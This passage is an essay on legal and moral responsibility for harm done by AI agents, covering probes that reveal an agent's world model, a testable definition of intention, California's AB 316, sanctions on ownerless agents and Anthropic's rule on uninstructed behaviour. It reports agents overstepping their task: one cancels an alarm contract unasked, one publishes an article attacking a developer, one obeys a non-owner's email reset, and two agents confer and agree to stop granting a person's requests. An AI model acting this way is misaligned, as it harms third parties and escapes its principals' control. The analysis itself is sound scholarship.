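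1. Give the agent a choice of two goals. It must send 100 reminders and get either at most 10 replies or more than 10, and its first action has to show which goal it is pursuing.
2. Repeat the offer with 11 replies as the dividing line, then 12, and so on.
3. Note where the agent switches from "more than" to "at most". An agent that nearly always pursues the likelier goal will switch close to the number of replies it can expect. If it switches at 30, its choices reflect a probability of about 30 per cent.
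4. Do the same for every action in every situation.

The answers form a model of what each action leads to. The better the agent performs and the longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate this model must be. The proof does not guarantee such a model for an agent that only pursues immediate results.

Richens and Everitt had proved a related result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). An agent that adapts its decisions well enough to a large range of changes in how its surroundings work must have learned an approximately correct causal model of them. An observer can work out which things the agent treats as causes of which others by changing the surroundings gradually and noting where its decision flips.

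These results weaken the view that the machine is a blind tool. They also affect the developer's responsibility, because if someone can get a prediction by asking questions, the developer could in principle have checked it before release. Checking everything an agent might do on the open internet would be impractical, but a developer could test how an agent chooses between cancelling an alarm contract and cancelling a streaming service.

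The results apply to agents that perform well across a wide range of goals or changes, so they tell us less about any one output. Ash may not be such an agent, since Ash didn't account for the copy of the email on the server. A good model can also leave out what matters morally. Ben's agent might predict perfectly that contract 4471 will end and the bill will fall, without representing his mother. An agent that could predict a harm may also give no weight to avoiding it.

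### Whose intention was it?

Prediction isn't intention, which is the other thing that Hart and Honoré's man with the petrol had. Francis Rhys Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), define intention so that one can test for it in a machine. The idea is that an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is among its reasons for acting. To find out, one imagines that the outcome will happen anyway, and asks whether some alternative would then serve the agent's goals at least as well. In symbols, with U for how well the goals are served on average, the outcome is intended if there is an alternative for which

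U(actual choice) ≤ U(alternative, with the outcome guaranteed).

Suppose Ben's agent counts only the euros it saves, and cancelling the alarm saves 35 a month. If the bill were going to fall by 35 euros anyway, the agent could do nothing and still score 35, so it intended the lower bill. If instead the alarm were going to stop working anyway but Ben would still have to pay for it, doing nothing would score 0 and cancelling would still score 35. The agent would still cancel, so leaving his mother without help was a side effect and not something it intended.

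When an agent acts for several reasons, guaranteeing just one of the outcomes it wants may not change its choice. Ward and colleagues therefore allow several outcomes to be guaranteed together, and count an outcome as intended only if leaving it out of the set would stop the guarantee from changing the agent's choice.

Under this definition, nobody intended the harm to Ben's mother. Ben and the agent both intended to save money, but only the agent intended to end that particular contract to do so. Ben could still be negligent, because negligence doesn't require an intention to harm. The definition is also narrower than some legal definitions. In English murder trials, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death he knew to be virtually certain, even if he didn't want it.

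To judge whether MJ Rathbun meant to damage Shambaugh's reputation, one would have to ask whether the agent would still have published its article if his reputation was going to suffer anyway. If it attacked him to pressure him into accepting its code, it could have skipped the article. If it was following an instruction in its personality file to call things out, it would have published regardless, and the damage was a side effect. Only repeated runs with the same models, file and history could settle this, and even the owner might not be able to set them up, having switched between several companies' models.

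The definition also makes intention rather easy to attribute. If we describe a thermostat as having the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, it intends to warm the room, since it could stay off if the room were going to warm up anyway. A machine can therefore have an intention in this sense without understanding that anyone could object to it. Such an intention is enough to explain why the machine acted, but not to make the machine responsible for the result.

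### AB 316

California has answered part of the question about the causal chain by statute. AB 316, written by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, applies to civil defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). These defendants cannot use the defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, last updated 1 January 2026).

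The same section expressly keeps other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets defendants point to the fault of "any other person or entity". If Ben's mother sued him in California, he couldn't defend himself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but he could argue that nobody would have expected it to touch an alarm contract, or that the developer should have made it ask first. She would still have to prove her case, because the law removes one defence without making anyone automatically liable. Krook's proposal would go much further by holding users liable for commonly known risks even when they were not at fault.

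This leaves much of the original difficulty in place. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, begins with the concern that autonomous systems behave in ways their developers and deployers can't foresee, which may make it hard for courts to apply rules based on foreseeability. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The law stops the machine from counting as an independent cause of the harm, but the jury still has to decide what the defendant should have foreseen.

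Holding an agent's owner liable doesn't help a victim who can't find the owner. Shambaugh knew that the agent MJ Rathbun had attacked him, but its owner never gave a name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. Under this proposal, courts could similarly sanction an AI agent itself, for example by seizing its operating capital, without deciding whether it is conscious. The remedy works for ships because they are valuable, but MJ Rathbun had a rented or borrowed virtual machine at most. For the scheme to work, agents would need to carry money or insurance before they did any harm.

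### Anthropic's rule for uninstructed behaviour

Developers can also include a rule about instructions in a machine's training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it to train them. The version on Anthropic's website at the end of May 2026 calls an output "uninstructed" if nobody explicitly requested it and it rests on Claude's own judgment. It states that "[u]ninstructed behaviors are generally held to a higher standard than instructed behaviors". As a comparison, it says that a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions.

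The cancelled alarm would count as uninstructed, because Ben asked only for lower bills. The less a user specifies, the more of the output falls under the stricter standard. This is sensible, because a user who lets a machine decide how to reach a goal relies on it to choose well. The rule governs Claude's conduct and doesn't determine legal liability. But a developer that trains its machine to take more care when acting without instructions can hardly claim later that it never expected uninstructed harm.

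The same passage treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that comes through "the free actions of a third party". A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a class to a future burglar. This is close to Hart and Honoré's principle, except that here the machine acts first and a human makes the later choice.

The comparison with the adviser works less well when the victim isn't the person giving the instructions. A client who orders a bad investment has chosen to risk his own money. Shambaugh made no such choice. If the owner had ordered the article, Shambaugh would have had a second party to blame, but he would have been no better off and the article would have been no more acceptable. Anthropic partly allows for this by adding that both advisers may have behaved wrongly.

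The rule also depends on whose instructions count. Natalie explicitly requested the email reset, but the account wasn't hers. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, a different company's model. Two other agents in the study, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner, Andy. When Natalie separately asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. After they exchanged summaries of their day, Doug warned Mira that Natalie was probing their files, and Mira replied that it would stop granting her such requests.
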